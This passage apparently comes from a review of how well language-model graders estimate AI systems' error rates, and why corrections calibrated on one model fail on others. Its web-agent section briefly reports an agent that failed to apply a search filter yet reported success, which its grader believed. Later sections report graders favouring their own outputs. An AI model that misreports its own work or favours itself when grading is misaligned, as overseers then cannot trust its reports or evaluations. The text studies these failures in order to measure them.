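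Asking the grader three times and taking the majority verdict would not help here, even if the verdicts were independent. The majority would catch 99% of blatant errors but only 43% of subtle ones, and the bias would still be ten points.

Ameur and colleagues tested the shared correction on a benchmark with four agents. They gave it the exact average *s* and *t* for the calibration data, so the only systematic error came from applying those averages to other agents. The largest bias was 24.5 percentage points, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time on average, and the correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. With random audits of each agent, the bias stayed below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time. The benchmark is semi-synthetic, so these results show how badly the correction can fail but don't measure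 its typical error.

### Web agents

For real data, Ameur and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs. They quote an earlier analysis, which they did not repeat, of how often three graders recognised a successful run:

| Grader | Shortest third of runs | Longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

Corrections calibrated on the other agents gave success rates between 18.6 points too low and 9.7 points too high. Run length may not be the cause of the problem, since long runs may also involve harder tasks.

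The benchmark's own paper, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), provides a partial check. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents. Over runs of all lengths, the AER graders marked about 72% of the successful runs as successful, and the GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini graders marked between 78% and 86%, depending on what the graders were shown of the final page. These rates are compatible with the breakdown by length if most successful runs were short.

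In Lù and colleagues' results, a GPT-4o grader also reversed the ranking of two models on the WebArena tasks. Experts judged that GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, while the grader put the rates at 50.0% and 52.6%. Relative to the experts, it overestimated GPT-4o's success rate by 7.7 percentage points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19.3.

Some of the graders' mistakes came from believing what an agent wrote about its own work. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then reported success, and the grader believed it. Li tested whether such reports mislead graders of code by randomly adding the agent's final message to some of the prompts. The acceptance rate for failed attempts changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, depending on the grader, and no change was clearly different from zero. A short message about code may be less misleading than an agent's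 running commentary on a web page that the grader can't fully see.

### Stronger coding agents

Li's main study directly examines whether stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. It covers 35 versions of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, most running different language models, on 250 real software problems. Tests had already shown which fixes worked. Three graders (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) saw each problem and proposed fix but not the test results.

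GPT-6 Sol's sensitivity ranged from 0.98 for one agent to 0.31 for another. To control for difficulty, Li compared each agent's failed fixes with other agents' on the same problem. The more often an agent succeeded, the more often the graders accepted its failed fixes, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. Graders were 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to accept failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents. A follow-up with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, found a correlation of 0.94, though it used the same 250 problems.

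One possible explanation is that stronger agents write more good fixes that the tests wrongly fail. Li had GPT-5.5 recheck a sample of fixes against the maintainers' own solution. Where a fix had failed the tests but at least two graders had accepted it, GPT-5.5 disputed the test result 23% of the time, but no more often for stronger agents. That counts against this explanation, although GPT-5.5 may share the graders' mistakes and no person has yet reviewed the fixes.

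Li then estimated the difference in success rate within each of 20 pairs of successive versions. The uncorrected difference was off by 3.8 points on average. Reusing the older version's *s* and *t* raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 combinations of grader and pair.

The uncorrected comparisons did fairly well because two errors partly cancelled. Imperfect graders shrink the difference between two versions, while their leniency towards the stronger version's failures widens it. The correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges the effect of the leniency, because it divides that effect by *J*, and the graders' median *J* was only 0.19 to 0.38. Simulated graders without this leniency also did worse after correction, but only by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

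Reusing error rates does less harm when the grader is better. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the grader, reusing the rates measured on the older version raised the estimate's error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. This result covers only the fixes it marked before it became unavailable.

### When the comparison comes out backwards

Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of that lead, in percentage points:

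| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with Qwen's *s* and *t* for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with each model's own *s* and *t* | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted PPI with labels for both models | +14.2 | +13.3 |

The 95% intervals for the shared correction lie entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong winner. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With these values, the bias formula predicts that the shared correction overestimates Gemma's error rate by about 46 points. The actual estimate was 75.6%, and the true rate was 23.4%.

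The grading task may have contributed to the difference. The graders saw the model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct option, while the reference label depended only on the final answer. Some of the right answers that Mistral Large marked wrong may therefore have had weak reasoning.

Separate corrections avoided a confident mistake, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Weighted PPI identified the right winner but overstated the lead, and its intervals excluded the true value. Both PPI results come from the same random split of the questions and the same human labels, so they count as one miss.

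Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each graded model and their difference, Δ*J*, with a confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for Δ*J* included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero, when the models were only 0.3 points apart.

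Δ*J* can be zero even when the bias is large. If *s* is 0.10 higher for the new model and *t* is 0.10 lower, *J* doesn't change, but the two terms in the bias formula have the same sign, so they don't cancel. With *J*₀ = 0.60, the corrected error rate is about 17 points too high, whatever the true rate. Comparing *s* and *t* separately is safer than comparing only *J*.

### Using labels from older models

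In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) try to make graders' error rates reusable from one graded model to another by pooling many graders and graded models. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, and each model then graded the feedback from all 14. People labelled the feedback from six of the models.

The 14 graders approved feedback far too often. Most passed more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback, and all of them missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote misestimated one model's error rate by 14.8 points, or by 4.8 points after Jain and colleagues repaired badly formatted verdicts. Rejecting feedback when at least four graders objected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but the researchers needed human labels to choose that threshold.

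Their regression applies the misclassification equation to every pair of graded model and grader. That gives 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns (14 error rates and each grader's *s* and *t*). The shares alone can't determine the error rates, because adding the same small amount to every model's error rate leaves all 196 shares unchanged if each grader's *t* rises and its *s* falls to compensate. Without labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback give that model's error rate and each grader's *s* and *t*, and with those labels the regression matched the four-vote rule. With five labelled models, the error fell to 1.2 points.

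This last figure, 1.2 points, is less impressive than it looks. Each test used five of the six labelled models for calibration and the sixth for testing, so 1.2 points is the average of six single-model errors, whereas the 2.8 points for the four-vote rule was the largest of six. Five of the models also had similar error rates, between 4.6% and 7.2%, while the sixth, GPT-4, had 13.5%. Guessing that each model has the median error rate of the other five, without using any grader, would be off by 1.8 points on average.

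The test therefore provides little evidence about a much stronger model. Jain and colleagues call stable grader error rates a strong assumption, and Li's results suggest that it would fail in a way that makes the corrected error rate too low. Graders in that study accepted more of the stronger agents' failures, which lowers *s*, and more of their successes, which raises *t*.

Small changes in a grader's error rates matter because the graders' *J* is only about 0.2. Suppose calibration on older models gives *s* = 0.25 and *t* = 0.96. A new model has a true error rate of 2%, and the grader catches 15% of its errors and passes 97% of its right answers. The corrected error rate is −3.6%. Adding graders would not fix this if their error rates all changed in the same direction.

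### Graders that mark their own answers

The assumption is especially doubtful when the grader and the graded model are the same or closely related. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often graders passed work that a program had shown to be wrong. They divided a grader's rate for its own work by its rate for unrelated models' work, which gives the ratio of the two values of 1 − *s*.

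On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for several others. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so its ratio is high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. On simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1.

GPT-5's own failures might be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often 12 graders misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, though it was zero in the easiest. General difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but GPT-5 might still have a misunderstanding of its own that leads it both to write the faulty program and to approve it.

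On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than four points out of 100, compared with the majority verdicts of five other graders. Some Gemma models also favoured models from their own family, but Llama models did not. In the test with simple instructions, using a panel of graders from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of what researchers call self-preference is confusion about hard questions. They studied cases where a grader chose between its own answer and a better one, then replaced the grader's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The graders often preferred that answer too, and this accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the earlier findings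 they re-examined lost statistical significance.

An evaluator gets a biased estimate under either explanation. If graders do badly on the questions they would get wrong themselves, then *s* depends on how many of a model's errors fall on those questions. When a grader grades its own answers, all of the errors do. Kim and colleagues found that graders inflate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to the grader, which fits the same pattern.

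The newest measurements are mixed on whether graders favour models from their own developer. On τ-bench, Li found that Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards Claude's failures than towards GPT-4o's, and GPT-6 Sol was more lenient towards GPT-4o's. But GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, was more lenient towards Claude's. With only two agents, favouritism is hard to separate from graders' general tendency to accept a stronger agent's failures.

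### What it costs to avoid the assumption

An evaluator can instead use a separate pair of error rates to correct the results for each type of answer, such as short and long ones. This requires labeled right and wrong answers of every type. The grader's error rates for a given type must also be the same for every model, so the types have to capture whatever affects its accuracy. Sorting by question would not be enough, because Li found large differences between agents on the same problem.

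The number of labels grows quickly with the number of types. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48, combining four lengths, four kinds of task and three levels of tool use, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures for each:

| Calibration labels | Share of the new agent's runs covered | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 points |
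| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 points |

Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own runs gave an average error of about two points. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many labels that 12% required, so the table doesn't show how many labels an audit would save.

For types of run without enough labels, the evaluator can report a range. In one example, 20% of the runs were of such a type, and the range for the overall error rate was 35.5% to 55.5%. The true rate was 47.5%. Applying the grader's accuracy on short runs to all runs gave an estimate of 56.9%, outside the range.

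Auditing every new model avoids the assumption, but comparing two similar versions takes many labels. Suppose their success rates differ by five percentage points and they get different results on a quarter of the tasks. By Li's calculation, an evaluator using a 300-task benchmark would have to label both versions' results on about 217 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A grader as informative as the typical one on AgentRewardBench reduces this only to 202. The grader helps little because the two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, and it has to be right about the tasks on which they differ.

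Auditing a single model can take little time. Jain and colleagues spent about 200 person-hours labelling roughly 5,000 pieces of feedback from five models. At that pace, labelling 200 randomly chosen pieces from a new model would take about eight hours. With an error rate near 7%, those labels alone would give an estimate that is off by about 1.4 percentage points on average. This is close to the regression's 1.2 points, and the estimate doesn't depend on the graders.

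Checking whether the old error rates still hold would take more labels than this. Some monitoring systems have the grader re-mark a fixed set of old answers, which detects changes in the grader but not in the models it grades. The evaluator needs labeled wrong answers from the new model, and wrong answers become scarce as models improve. If the new model's error rate is 5%, a random sample of 200 answers contains about ten wrong ones, which would measure an *s* of 0.70 only to within about 28 percentage points. The same 200 labels measure the error rate itself to within about three points.
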